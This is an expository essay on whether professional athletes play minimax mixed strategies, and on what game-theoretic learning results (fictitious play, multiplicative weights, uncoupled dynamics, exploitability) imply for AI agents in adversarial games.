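If professionals do badly in laboratory card games because the games are unfamiliar, they should do better in a familiar one. In *Blind Stealing*, Van Essen and Wooders (2013) used a simple poker game to compare 34 students who played poker online with 42 who had no poker experience. One player, the "small blind", puts one chip into the pot, and the other, the "big blind", puts in two. Each receives a card from a deck of one ace and three kings. The small blind either folds or bets three more chips. If the small blind bets, the big blind can fold or add two chips to call. After a call, an ace wins the pot of eight chips, and two kings split it.

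A small blind with an ace should always bet, and one with a king should bluff half the time. A big blind who holds a king and faces a bet is then equally likely to be up against an ace or a king. Calling costs two chips and returns four against a king and nothing against an ace, so it breaks even on average. The big blind should call with a king three quarters of the time to make bluffing break even as well.

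The experienced players called at the equilibrium rate, while the novices called too often. Both groups bet too often, the novices more so. Individuals in both groups varied more than the theory allows, though the experienced players varied less than the novices. By the second half of the session, the novices had moved towards equilibrium and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

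The novices therefore learned to play unpredictably after a few hours or less at the right task, which the professionals did not manage in Hide and Seek despite years of high-level poker. This is good evidence that unpredictability depends on practice at the specific task, and that the Spanish footballers' performance, even taken at face value, is the exception. Players can also carry habits over from a familiar game. Van Essen and Wooders found from records of some players' online games that those who bet aggressively online also did so in the laboratory, whether or not it suited the new payoffs.

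Green, Rao and Rothschild (2019) also found that performance depended on context in *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*. Professionals did much worse on a task with the same logical structure as one they were skilled at, but without the familiar cues. In an earlier version (2016), they also found that the experts improved with repetition, and faster than novices of comparable ability, so experience elsewhere may help people learn a new task even when it does not help them at the start. Levitt and colleagues saw no such improvement over 150 rounds in the proportions their subjects chose.

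## What match records leave out

The argument from sport to AI has four premises:

1. Professional athletes play close to minimax.
2. They got there without coordinating.
3. High stakes and long practice got them there.
4. AI agents in adversarial settings are subject to the same causes.

Researchers can use match records to test how closely athletes play to minimax. The records provide little evidence about coordination or causes, because they show how athletes play after years of practice, not how they developed their mixed strategies.

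### Stakes and practice

Kovash and Levitt found that baseball pitchers threw too many fastballs and American football teams passed too seldom, despite high stakes and plenty of practice. In the laboratory, poker novices moved towards equilibrium within a single session. Stakes and practice are therefore not enough to ensure equilibrium play, and years of practice may not be necessary in a simple game with quick results.

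Ice hockey could be a cleaner test, because teams now practise shootouts less. According to TribLive's *Shootouts are rarer for the Penguins and the NHL*, the Pittsburgh Penguins averaged 10.4 shootouts a season in the league's first ten seasons with shootouts and 5.7 in the next nine. Under one former coach, nearly every practice ended with a shootout tournament. A later coach held them only occasionally, and most teams followed the same pattern. If practice keeps players near equilibrium, shooters and goalkeepers should have drifted away from it over those years.

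### Learning or selection

Palacios-Huerta chose professionals partly because they are people "for whom arguably no learning is involved". This makes them good subjects for testing equilibrium, but their play is poor evidence of how anyone reaches it.

Professional tennis players could look like minimax players even if none of them ever learned. Each young player might have a fixed way of returning serve, and those who were easy to read would lose and leave the tour. Gauriot and colleagues suspect this has partly happened in men's tennis. This selection could be strong. By their conversion of points into matches, a receiver who leans left half the time instead of two thirds of the time would lose about two matches in three to otherwise equal opponents, if every server exploited the error fully.

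But a receiver who makes this error loses matches because of it only if servers notice it or already happen to favour the left. Selection therefore weeds out these receivers most effectively when servers are learning.

Football clubs also select their penalty takers. Kallas, reporting for Reuters from the 2026 World Cup, quotes Spain's coach Luis de la Fuente: "Not everybody can shoot a penalty." The University of Queensland (2026) reports that one researcher thinks most such decisions still rest on intuition. Even a manager who relies on intuition will probably replace a player who keeps missing, and Palacios-Huerta individually tested only kickers with at least 30 penalties in about five years. His tables imply that those 22 kickers scored 82% of their penalties and all the others together scored about 77.5%. The gap is barely larger than chance would readily produce, and accurate shooting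 could explain it as well as unpredictability could.

To separate learning from selection, researchers would have to follow the same players from youth onwards, including those who drop out. Palacios-Huerta later studied the penalties Diego Maradona took throughout his professional career. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021), reports equal scoring rates across strategies and serially independent choices. But a player who kept the job for a whole career is the kind that selection retains. A single test of the whole career also cannot show whether his early penalties fit the theory less well than his later ones.

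Match records also don't show why junior tennis players fit minimax theory less well than men in Gauriot and colleagues' test. Juniors may improve with experience, or the weaker ones may never turn professional.

Sentana tested directly for learning in his training-ground experiment with teenage footballers. In his model, players start out equally likely to choose left, centre or right, and a success makes them more likely to repeat the choice that produced it. A player who learns this way should choose differently after a goal than after a miss. Sentana tested the kicker and the goalkeeper in each of the 26 pairs. Five of the 52 tests showed a link between the previous outcome and the next choice at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. Two of the five players changed direction after missing and kept the same direction after scoring, as the model predicts, but two others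 switched too often after a goal.

This is weak evidence against learning. The experiment lasted three weeks, and the tests covered only the effect of the previous kick, whereas in the model a player's propensities build up over many kicks. The better fit among Sentana's oldest players does not settle whether players learn, either. None of the six kickers in the team of 17- to 19-year-olds failed the test of equal success at the 5% level, but one of them never missed, so his success rates were necessarily equal. The six also took only about 17 penalties each, compared with about 26 in the least experienced team, and had already come through several years of selection for a strong youth team.

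Selection weakens the claim that professionals learned to mix well through stakes and practice, but not the finding that established professionals do so. If selection is the main reason they mix well, the finding applies best to populations of AI agents from which developers remove the exploitable ones, and less to a single agent that gains experience.

### What players know about each other

Professional footballers know a great deal about their opponents, although they do not agree on a mix with them. Television showed almost every penalty even in the 1990s, and Palacios-Huerta cites interviews with players from the 1960s onwards who kept written dossiers on opponents. In Fox Sports' *The Art Of Penalty Shootouts*, the goalkeeper Brad Guzan describes carrying "a piece of paper with their names and their tendencies".

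Such files can change the equilibrium. In *The Penalty-Kick Game under Incomplete Information*, Coloma (2012) analyses a goalkeeper who does not know which of two types the kicker is. Typically one type mixes and the other always does the same thing.

The scoring table from Palacios-Huerta's penalties can show why. Suppose half of all kickers score at the rates in that table, and the other half differ only in scoring 78% instead of 69.92% when they shoot to their strong side and the goalkeeper guesses correctly. A goalkeeper who cannot tell them apart has to use the same mix against both, and no single mix makes both types indifferent. In equilibrium, the goalkeeper dives to the weak side 42% of the time, which makes the ordinary kickers indifferent. The better kickers then score 84% on their strong side and 80% on their weak side, so they always choose the strong side. To keep the goalkeeper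 indifferent, the ordinary kickers must shoot to the weak side much more often than they otherwise would.

| Share of kicks to the weak side | Goalkeeper knows the type | Goalkeeper does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kicker | 39% | 64% |
| Kicker with the better strong side | 29% | 0% |

Once goalkeepers can identify the better kickers from a file, those kickers have to start mixing, and their scoring rate falls from 84% to 83%. Some of the mixing in individual players' records may therefore depend on goalkeepers knowing whom they face.

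This doesn't undermine the finding about athletes, but it limits how far the finding extends to machines. A tennis server can work out the 8/15 mix alone only by knowing the four numbers in the table. Professionals get a rough idea of those numbers from experience, film and coaching. A newly deployed agent that meets a stranger may have none of these. Even if it reaches an equilibrium, some agents in that equilibrium may be completely predictable once somebody identifies them.

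Coaches also give players common habits. Kallas reports that England's national team follows its football association's penalty programme in detail, and that Brazil's coach, Carlo Ancelotti, splits the squad into two teams for full rehearsals while he studies the players' body language and tendencies. Such coaching can move many players towards the same mix without any of them working it out.

Some of the advice came from the minimax research. *Improving the odds of winning in professional football*, the London School of Economics' account of the influence of its own professor, Palacios-Huerta, reports that clubs including Chelsea and Barcelona received recommendations based on his data and methods. The England and Netherlands teams consulted his work during the 2010 World Cup. This advice came after the penalties in his original study, so it cannot explain why they fit minimax. The penalties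 that Tuyls and colleagues analysed are more recent, but they came from so many competitions that advice to a few teams could hardly have produced the averages.

The popularity of these files also gives some reason to doubt that kickers play the equilibrium. If kickers were in equilibrium against the goalkeepers they faced, a goalkeeper could not save more penalties by studying their tendencies and changing where he dives. Geir Jordet, a Norwegian researcher who collected video of 718 shootout penalties, told Kallas that goalkeepers had gained "a little bit of an edge" at the 2026 World Cup, partly through better use of data. If he is right, kickers in that tournament were exploitable. But an expert's impression during a tournament is much weaker evidence than the tests on thousands of penalties.

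### A setting that helps

The rules of a penalty kick make equilibrium unusually easy to reach. The two players have opposed interests and only two or three main actions each, so a few dozen attempts give some idea of how well each action works. The ball always starts from the same spot, the goalkeeper must stay on the line until the kick, and everyone else must stand at least ten yards (9.15 metres) away. The players move almost simultaneously and see the result immediately.

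Baseball and American football lack several of these features. A play in American football involves 22 people and dozens of possible formations, and the value of a run or a pass may become clear only much later in the match. Play in both sports departs from minimax, as one would expect if a simple setting helps players follow it, but the larger samples also make smaller errors detectable.

The athletes played in a setting that helped them, with a short list of actions, one opponent and prompt results. Their achievement still counts, but it can be compared only with that of AI agents playing similar games.

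Even in a penalty, the kicker and goalkeeper do not always choose simultaneously. Some kickers wait for the goalkeeper to move and then shoot to the other side. *A field simulation study of the effectiveness of penalty kick strategies*, an experiment with ten intermediate-level players, found that changing direction late increased errors and reduced accuracy. Goalkeepers can also exploit the waiting. According to Jordet, Morocco's Yassine Bounou makes a double feint along the line so that the kicker expects him to go one way, then dives the other.

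A penalty record that lists only "left" and "right" doesn't show whether the kicker waited for the goalkeeper to move before choosing a side. If many kickers did this successfully, their shots would tend to go away from the dive, but Palacios-Huerta found no more connection between the directions of shots and dives than chance would produce. Waiting therefore casts little doubt on his finding, although it may matter more in recent football.

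Tennis receivers can also move early. *Minimax Under Pressure* describes the 1980 Wimbledon final between John McEnroe and Björn Borg. When serving from the left-hand half of the court, McEnroe went down the middle almost exactly half the time overall, but only 20% of the time at 30–40. In the fourth-set tie-break he served to Borg's backhand almost every time, and by the end Borg was moving far over to that side before McEnroe served. A record of serve directions and points won leaves out Borg's movement, and the overall share of serves down the middle makes McEnroe look far less predictable than he was.

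### Choices nobody recorded

A server also chooses speed and spin, and a penalty taker chooses height, power and a run-up. Gauriot and colleagues point out that a test of equilibrium can legitimately combine different kinds of serve in the same direction. If every kind of serve a player uses wins equally often, then serves to the left and right must also win equally often overall.

Even when a server wins equally often to the left and right, some kinds of serve can win more often than others. Suppose a server wins 65% of points on serves to the right, 70% on flat serves to the left and 60% on sliced serves to the left, and hits the two left serves equally often. The overall win rate to the left is also 65%, so the standard test doesn't detect a problem. But if 8/15 of all serves go left, the server could win about 2.7 more points per hundred by hitting every left serve flat, until the receiver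 adjusted.

Sentana Lledo found that professional penalty takers' success rates were no longer equal when he treated shot height as part of the choice. This result calls for some caution because researchers can see where the ball went but not where the kicker aimed. If a shot aimed low flies over the bar, it may count as a failed high shot and make high shots look less successful than they are.

The scoring tables cover only what happens once the kicker has reached the ball, so they also leave out managers' choices, such as the order of kickers in a shootout. A researcher at the University of Queensland recommends that a team shooting first order its kickers from best to worst, and that a team shooting second put its strongest and most resilient kickers fourth and fifth.

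These omissions weaken the finding about athletes. The evidence supports near-minimax play in a simplified game of left against right, but provides much less support for it in the full game. The omissions weaken the extension to AI agents even more, because a program that writes text or code has vastly more possible actions than a penalty taker, and there is no obvious way to reduce them to two.

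### Where the randomness comes from

Players may not need to randomise deliberately, because small changes in how they feel could make their choices unpredictable. In the tennis example, suppose that before each point the server senses whether the left serve will work slightly better or worse than usual. The difference is at most one percentage point either way, with every value equally likely, and the receiver cannot detect it. The server then picks whichever serve seems better.

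In equilibrium, the server goes left whenever the left serve feels no more than 0.07 points worse than usual. This happens 8/15 of the time, the same share as in the original mix. The receiver leans left 66.5% of the time instead of 66.7%. The serves look random to the receiver even though the server isn't randomizing. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that small private variations in payoffs can produce almost any mixed equilibrium in this way.

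Changes in how players feel probably don't fully explain how they vary their serves in tennis. A sore shoulder or a confident mood usually lasts for more than one point, so players who followed such feelings should repeat serves too often. But most professionals whose serves aren't random switch too often. Muscle memory or a habit of alternating may affect their choices more than these feelings do.

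Some penalty takers choose their shot too early for any momentary sensation to help. The University of Melbourne's *Penalty shootouts aren't a lottery* quotes José Mourinho, who coached Harry Kane, as saying that Kane chooses how to take a penalty a few days before the game and then practises that shot. Kane can still be unpredictable as long as the goalkeeper cannot discover or deduce his choice.

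The source of the randomness does not affect the finding about athletes, and a program that can call a random number generator has a better source than a human body. An agent without a generator is in a weaker position than Kane. If it always makes the same choice in the same situation, an opponent can run a copy of it to predict its choice.

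## What theory says about learners who do not communicate

A player with a perfect random number generator still needs a reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. In the tennis example, every mix of serves does equally well against a receiver who plays the equilibrium strategy, so the server gains nothing on the current point by serving left with probability exactly 8/15.

### Why an indifferent player would mix

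One reason for a server to play the minimax mix is that it protects the server if the receiver adapts. Against a receiver in equilibrium, no other mix would do better, so the server gives up nothing for this protection.

Against a weak opponent, a server who plays the safe mix wins fewer points than one who exploits the opponent's mistakes could. Playing safe is guaranteed to lead to equilibrium only in zero-sum games. In Goeree and Holt's game with the 320-cent prize, the row player's safest mix was far from the equilibrium mix.

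Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, gave the other answer, now known as purification: small private differences in payoffs tip the balance, so a player is almost never indifferent. The earlier tennis example gave such private feelings only to the server. If the receiver has the same kind of feeling about leaning left, and both players simply choose whichever action seems better, these are the results in equilibrium:

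| Largest private difference | Server goes left | Receiver leans left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 54.1% | 66.5% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 53.4% | 66.7% |
| None (the mixed equilibrium) | 53.3% | 66.7% |

As the private differences shrink, the frequencies of these definite choices approach the mixed equilibrium.

Purification resolves the puzzle of indifference, but it assumes the players are already in equilibrium. The server can tell which serve is better on a given day only by already knowing that the receiver leans left 66.5% of the time. Harsanyi's theorem does not explain how the server learns this.

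### What rational players can work out

Even if both players are rational and know it, reasoning about each other can justify any choice by either of them. A server might go left because she expects the receiver to lean right. She might expect that because she thinks the receiver expects a serve to the right, which he might expect because he thinks she expects him to lean left, and so on.

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) treats a mixed strategy as one player's uncertainty about the other. Under this interpretation, "8/15" describes what the receiver believes about the next serve, though the server may have a definite serve in mind. The paper proves that if two players know each other's payoffs and beliefs, and each knows that the other is rational, then those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

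To prove this, suppose the receiver thinks a left serve is possible. The receiver knows the server's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that the server will choose a best response to those beliefs, so a left serve must be one. Otherwise the receiver would have ruled it out. The same holds for every action that either player considers possible, and beliefs that allow only best responses are an equilibrium.

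Knowing an opponent's beliefs is a demanding condition. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might meet it by knowing the statistics a salesman has about customers. A penalty taker who knows what is in the goalkeeper's file is in a similar position, but two strangers lack this kind of information about each other.

With three players, even this much knowledge does not guarantee an equilibrium. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, two players play matching pennies, where each shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A third player can take a sure payoff of 2 or a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails. But the third player thinks the two choices are linked and match three times in four, so the bet seems worth 2.25. In equilibrium the choices are independent,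 so the bet is worth only 1.5 and the third player should refuse it. To exclude such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the players' beliefs differ only because their information differs, and that everyone knows everyone's beliefs, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Foster and Young found in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that rational players sometimes cannot learn each other's strategies by playing repeatedly. In their example, two people play matching pennies every day for prizes such as an ice-cream cone or a milkshake, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Suppose that after ten days the second player predicts heads from the first with probability 12.7%. The second player will randomise only if that probability makes heads and tails *exactly* equally good. The possible histories lead to only a limited list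 of predictions, while tastes can take any value in a range, so the chance of an exact tie is zero.

The second player therefore makes a definite choice. A good forecaster would predict it and make a definite choice in reply, but no pair of definite choices is stable in matching pennies, so at least one player's forecast must be wrong. Foster and Young prove a general version for players who plan ahead. They take a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to mix fully, and change its payoffs slightly at random. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the opponent, and play does not stay close to equilibrium.

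In purification, private payoffs keep changing. The tennis server had a new feeling before every point, which kept the serves unpredictable, whereas Foster and Young's players have fixed tastes. Foster and Young's result also depends on perfect optimisation, because players who ignored tiny differences in payoff could still mix. The result concerns what the players can predict, so the long-run frequencies of their choices may still match the equilibrium.

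### Responding to the average

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far. By Robinson's theorem, these averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Suppose two players use it in matching pennies, both start with heads, and each keeps their current choice in a tie. The player who wants a match then shows heads 3 times, tails 10, heads 18, tails 26 and heads 34, and each later run is eight rounds longer than the one before. The share of heads is 60% after 91 rounds and 47% after 993, so it is slowly approaching one half. But an opponent who noticed the pattern could win almost every round.

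The averages can also converge slowly. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t* after *t* rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds would make it ten times smaller. Wang (2025) disproved this in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only like 1/*t*^(1/3). Earlier counterexamples relied on breaking ties between actions in a way that slowed convergence, but Wang's game has no ties after the first round.

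Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that fictitious play can converge at arbitrarily slow polynomial rates. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, they construct a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the error shrinks like 1/*t*^(1/*k*). When *k* is 8, each player has 76 actions, and making the error ten times smaller takes about 100 million times as many rounds. They also checked the proof by computer. These games are specially built, and fictitious play meets Karlin's rate in some simpler games, including versions of rock-paper-scissors.

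If a game has many equilibria, the averages may approach the set of equilibria without settling on any one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives conditions under which this must happen however the players break ties. In one simple game that meets these conditions, a player can choose the first of two actions with any probability from 25% to 75% in equilibrium. Failing to settle does little harm, because all of a player's equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game guarantee the same value.

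### When both players have low regret

Fictitious play can switch completely from one action to another when the averages barely change. The multiplicative weights method shifts probability gradually, and *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* describes it as a soft version of fictitious play. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of every action by *e*^(η × payoff), where η is the step size, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two actions each start at 50%, and the first would have earned 1 and the second 0, then with η = 0.04 the probability of the first rises to 51%.

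*Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) shows that this learner's average result comes close to that of the best fixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. The shortfall is the learner's regret, which here means how much more per round the best single action in hindsight would have earned than the learner did.

A short proof bounds the regret of a learner who has two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The learner gives each action the weight *e*^(η × its total payoff so far) and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight.

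- The two weights add up to 2 at the start.
- In a round where the learner's mix earns *u* on average, the total weight grows by a factor of at most *e*^(η*u* + η²/8), by a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma.
- After *T* rounds with total earnings *U*, the total weight is therefore at most 2*e*^(η*U* + η²*T*/8).
- The total is also at least the weight of the best action, *e*^(η*B*), where *B* is what that action would have earned.

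Taking logarithms gives *B* − *U* ≤ (ln 2)/η + η*T*/8. The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln 2/*T*), and dividing by *T* then gives

average regret ≤ √(ln 2/(2*T*)).

The learner needs about 3,470 rounds and a step size of 0.04 to guarantee an average regret of 0.01. Halving the regret takes four times as many rounds.

If both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to equilibrium. Suppose a server and a receiver each have an average regret of at most *e*. Let *w* be the share of points the server won on average, *S* the server's average probability of going left, and *R* the receiver's average probability of leaning left. As before, *W* is the server's chance of winning.

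1. A serve's chance of winning is a straight-line function of the receiver's mix. Using one serve throughout would therefore have won as often as using it against the average mix *R*. The server's regret is at most *e*, so no serve wins more than *w* + *e* against *R*.
2. By the same reasoning, no lean holds the server below *w* − *e* against *S*.
3. *W*(*S*, *R*) therefore lies between *w* − *e* and *w* + *e*.
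4. If the receiver stays at *R*, the server can raise the win rate from at least *w* − *e* to at most *w* + *e*, a gain of no more than 2*e*. The receiver can likewise gain no more than 2*e* by changing while the server stays at *S*.

This makes the two averages a 2*e*-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2*e* by changing alone. After 3,470 rounds, 2*e* is two points in a hundred. The argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem. Steps 1 and 2 show that the two players' guarantees are at most 2*e* apart, and since learners can make *e* arbitrarily small, the guarantees must be equal.

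This is the best theoretical support for the idea that agents can reach a mixed equilibrium without coordinating. The players can use different methods and don't need to know each other's payoffs. They don't even need to know that they are playing a game, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) note in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*.

But the guarantee is loose over short periods. For the roughly 75 serves in one of Walker and Wooders's point games, the bound on regret is 6.8 points in a hundred, which is larger than most of the errors the tennis tests were designed to detect. The method as described also requires the learner to see what the other action would have earned, and a server who serves left doesn't find out what a serve to the right would have done.

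### Averages that settle while strategies cycle

The proof concerns average strategies, and the players' strategies at a given moment may behave quite differently. Time-average convergence means that play averaged over the whole history approaches equilibrium, while last-iterate convergence means that the current strategies do.

Matching pennies shows the difference. Let *p* be the current probability of heads for the player who wants a match, and *q* the current probability for the other player. If both use multiplicative weights with extremely small steps, their strategies change at the rates

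d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1) and d*q*/d*t* = −*q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1).

The first player moves towards heads when the second favours heads, and the second moves away from whatever the first favours. Under these two equations the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) never changes. The product is 0.0625 at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are one half, and smaller everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium can never reach it.

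If the first player starts at 80% heads and the second at 50%, the product stays at 0.04. The first player's probability of heads swings between 80% and 20% forever, although its average over each full cycle is exactly 50%. At the extremes, an opponent who knew the player's current strategy could win 80% of rounds.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions, the players' strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began, from almost any starting point. The result holds for a family of learning methods that includes multiplicative weights, even if the two players use different methods from that family.

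Real algorithms update strategies in discrete steps. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that these steps move the strategies away from an equilibrium in which players use all their actions and towards the boundary, where they stop using some of them. This happens even if the two players use different step sizes or the steps shrink over time.

With a step size of 0.04, each cycle takes about 314 rounds and the drift is slow. If the first player starts at 55% heads and the second at 50%, then after 3,470 rounds both players' probabilities are swinging between roughly 40% and 60%, twice as far from equilibrium as at the start. Yet each player's average over the whole period is within a quarter of a percentage point of 50%.

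Such players would pass one test used on tennis serves, equal success rates, because heads and tails win equally often over full cycles. They would eventually fail another, serial independence, because a player who currently favours heads will probably show heads again in the next round. Fictitious play and multiplicative weights both produce too few switches, so neither explains why most professional tennis players switch sides too often.

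### Making the current strategy converge

A small change to the update can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. The optimistic version of multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff in the formula with twice the latest payoff minus the one before. In effect, the learner assumes that the latest change in payoffs will repeat. When the advantage of heads is shrinking, the learner therefore starts turning back earlier and overshoots less.

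In the example with a step size of 0.04, the standard update doubles the swings over 3,470 rounds, while the optimistic update halves them, to between about 47.5% and 52.5%. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) draws the same contrast between optimistic methods and standard ones, whose day-to-day strategies diverge from equilibrium.

Regularisation can also stop the cycling. It penalises players for moving far from a reference strategy, such as choosing each action equally often. The penalty pulls their strategies inward until they settle, but it also shifts where they settle. Suppose each tennis player receives a bonus of 0.05 times the entropy of their mix, a measure of randomness that is highest at 50:50. The server then settles on going left 59% of the time and the receiver on leaning left 63%, instead of 53% and 67%. A perfect opponent could win about 0.9 extra points in a hundred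 against either player. With a bonus one tenth as large, they settle at 54.1% and 66.5%.

The players can reach the true equilibrium by gradually reducing the penalty or by repeatedly changing the reference strategy to the one they last settled on. Developers have also used the second method for the board game Stratego.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) has each player play the running average of the strategies that a standard learning method produces in the background. The learning method requires each action's payoff against the opponent's latest background strategy, but the opponent is playing an average too. If *v*ₜ is an action's payoff against the opponent's average after *t* rounds, the player can calculate the missing payoff as *t* × *v*ₜ − (*t* − 1) × *v*ₜ₋₁. When the background method is optimistic multiplicative weights, the error in the current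 strategies shrinks at a rate of about 1/*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds.

Progress is much slower when players see only the payoff of the action they took, as a tennis server does. The best earlier guarantees bounded the error of the current strategies by about 1/*T*^(1/8) after *T* rounds, or 1/*T*^(1/6) on average. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026) improves this to about 1/*T*^(1/4). Even at that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes roughly 10,000 times as many rounds.

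Researchers call these methods "uncoupled" because the players do not communicate. *The Harder Path* (2026) points out that a complete ban on communication is hard to define, since each player's losses still depend on the other's actions. These results also require a more practical kind of coordination, because they assume that both players follow the prescribed method. A developer who trains both players can easily arrange this, but two agents from different companies may not follow it. The regret guarantee holds for any two low-regret methods, but it covers only the averages.

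### Other kinds of games

If the game is not zero-sum, even the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley showed this for fictitious play in 1964 with a game of three actions per player:

| Payoffs (row player, column player) | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose they use fictitious play, start with Row 1 and Column 1, and keep their current action in a tie. The row player then chooses Row 1 for 3 rounds, Row 2 for 11, Row 3 for 31, Row 1 for 73 and Row 2 for 164. Each run is more than twice as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up more than half of the history. Row 1 accounts for 64% of the row player's choices after 118 rounds, and Row 2 accounts for 62% after 282. In matching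 pennies, each run was only eight rounds longer than the last, so each new run made up a smaller share of the history.

A better learning rule would not solve the problem in general. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player adjusts using everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. This holds even among games with only one Nash equilibrium.

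One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, all three choose each action half the time. A slight change in player 3's payoffs can move player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 52% while leaving the other two at 50%. Player 1 must then stay at 52% in the altered game. Because player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs, player 1 must also stay at 52% in the original game whenever the others are at 50%. The same reasoning applies to the other players, so a player who alone moves away from 50% has no direct tendency to return. Hart and Mas-Colell show that the equilibrium therefore cannot be stable.

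This result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games. Each player's payoffs are the negative of the opponent's, so players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) shows that in some games no learning rule of a very general kind leads to equilibrium from every starting point, even if the rule can use all the players' payoffs. The longer preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), describes one such game, a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. In some similar games, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the players cannot even be sure of reaching a point where nobody could gain more than about 0.09 by changing strategy.

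These theorems cover deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies. Random rules can do better, and Milionis and colleagues acknowledge that one of those Hart and Mas-Colell studied later reaches approximate equilibria. In most games, the equilibria also do not form awkward shapes like the loop, and for these games Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that works, though setting it up can take exponentially long. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that a practical rule for all games would imply P = PPAD. Computers could then quickly find an equilibrium of any game, which most experts doubt.

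Players who do not communicate can, however, learn to play a *correlated* equilibrium in any game. In a correlated equilibrium, the players' actions may be linked, as if a mediator privately recommended an action to each of them, and nobody gains by disobeying. In Shapley's game, a mediator could choose at random among the six cells where somebody earns 1. A row player told to choose Row 1 would know that the column player was equally likely to have been told Column 1 or Column 2. The row player would earn one half on average from either Row 1 or Row 2 and nothing from Row 3, and so would gain nothing by disobeying. Each player earns one half on average, compared with one third in the Nash equilibrium.

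Learners have no mediator, but they have all seen the same history, and responding to it can link their choices. Hart and Mas-Colell find it striking that players learning separately can reliably reach a correlated equilibrium, which involves coordination, but not a Nash equilibrium, which involves none. They half-jokingly propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which some coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it.

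The low regret that multiplicative weights guarantees leads to a weaker outcome, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to a single action before hearing the recommendation, though some might gain by disobeying it afterwards. The difference hardly matters in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's overall mix is still a minimax strategy. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that in other games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of actions that are each worse than some alternative, whatever the other players do.

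## Agents trained to play games

Developers have trained strong agents for many two-player zero-sum games, which show how such learning methods work in practice. Wins are the usual measure of success, but an agent can beat every opponent it meets and still have a weakness that none of them found. Exploitability is a better measure of how close an agent is to equilibrium, because it measures how the agent does against the most damaging opponent possible.

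### Finding the most damaging opponent

Kuhn poker, a standard test game, is small enough to solve by hand. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without betting. After a check, the second player can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call by matching it, or fold and lose the chip already in. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

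Suppose an agent makes every decision by tossing a coin. The opponent's best response is to choose the action that wins the most chips on average with each card. If the opponent moves first with the jack and bets, it wins 1 chip when the agent folds and loses 2 when the agent calls, an average loss of 0.5. Checking and then folding to any bet loses 1, so betting is better. Betting wins an average of 0.5 with the queen and 1.5 with the king, and checking does no better with either. Averaged over the three cards, the opponent wins 0.5 chips a hand when it moves first. The same calculation gives 0.42 when it moves second, so the coin-tossing agent's exploitability is the average of the two, about 0.46 chips a hand.

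A best response may use only what the player can see, which here means the card in hand and the betting so far. Game theorists call each situation a player can distinguish an information set. Kuhn poker has 12 of them, and Leduc poker, a slightly larger test game, has 936. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes exact exploitability in games with 6 million to 27 million information sets, taking roughly 30 to 90 seconds per agent.

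Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for this method. *Approximate exploitability* instead freezes the agent and trains an opponent against it. Because the agent is fixed, training the opponent is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent would win.

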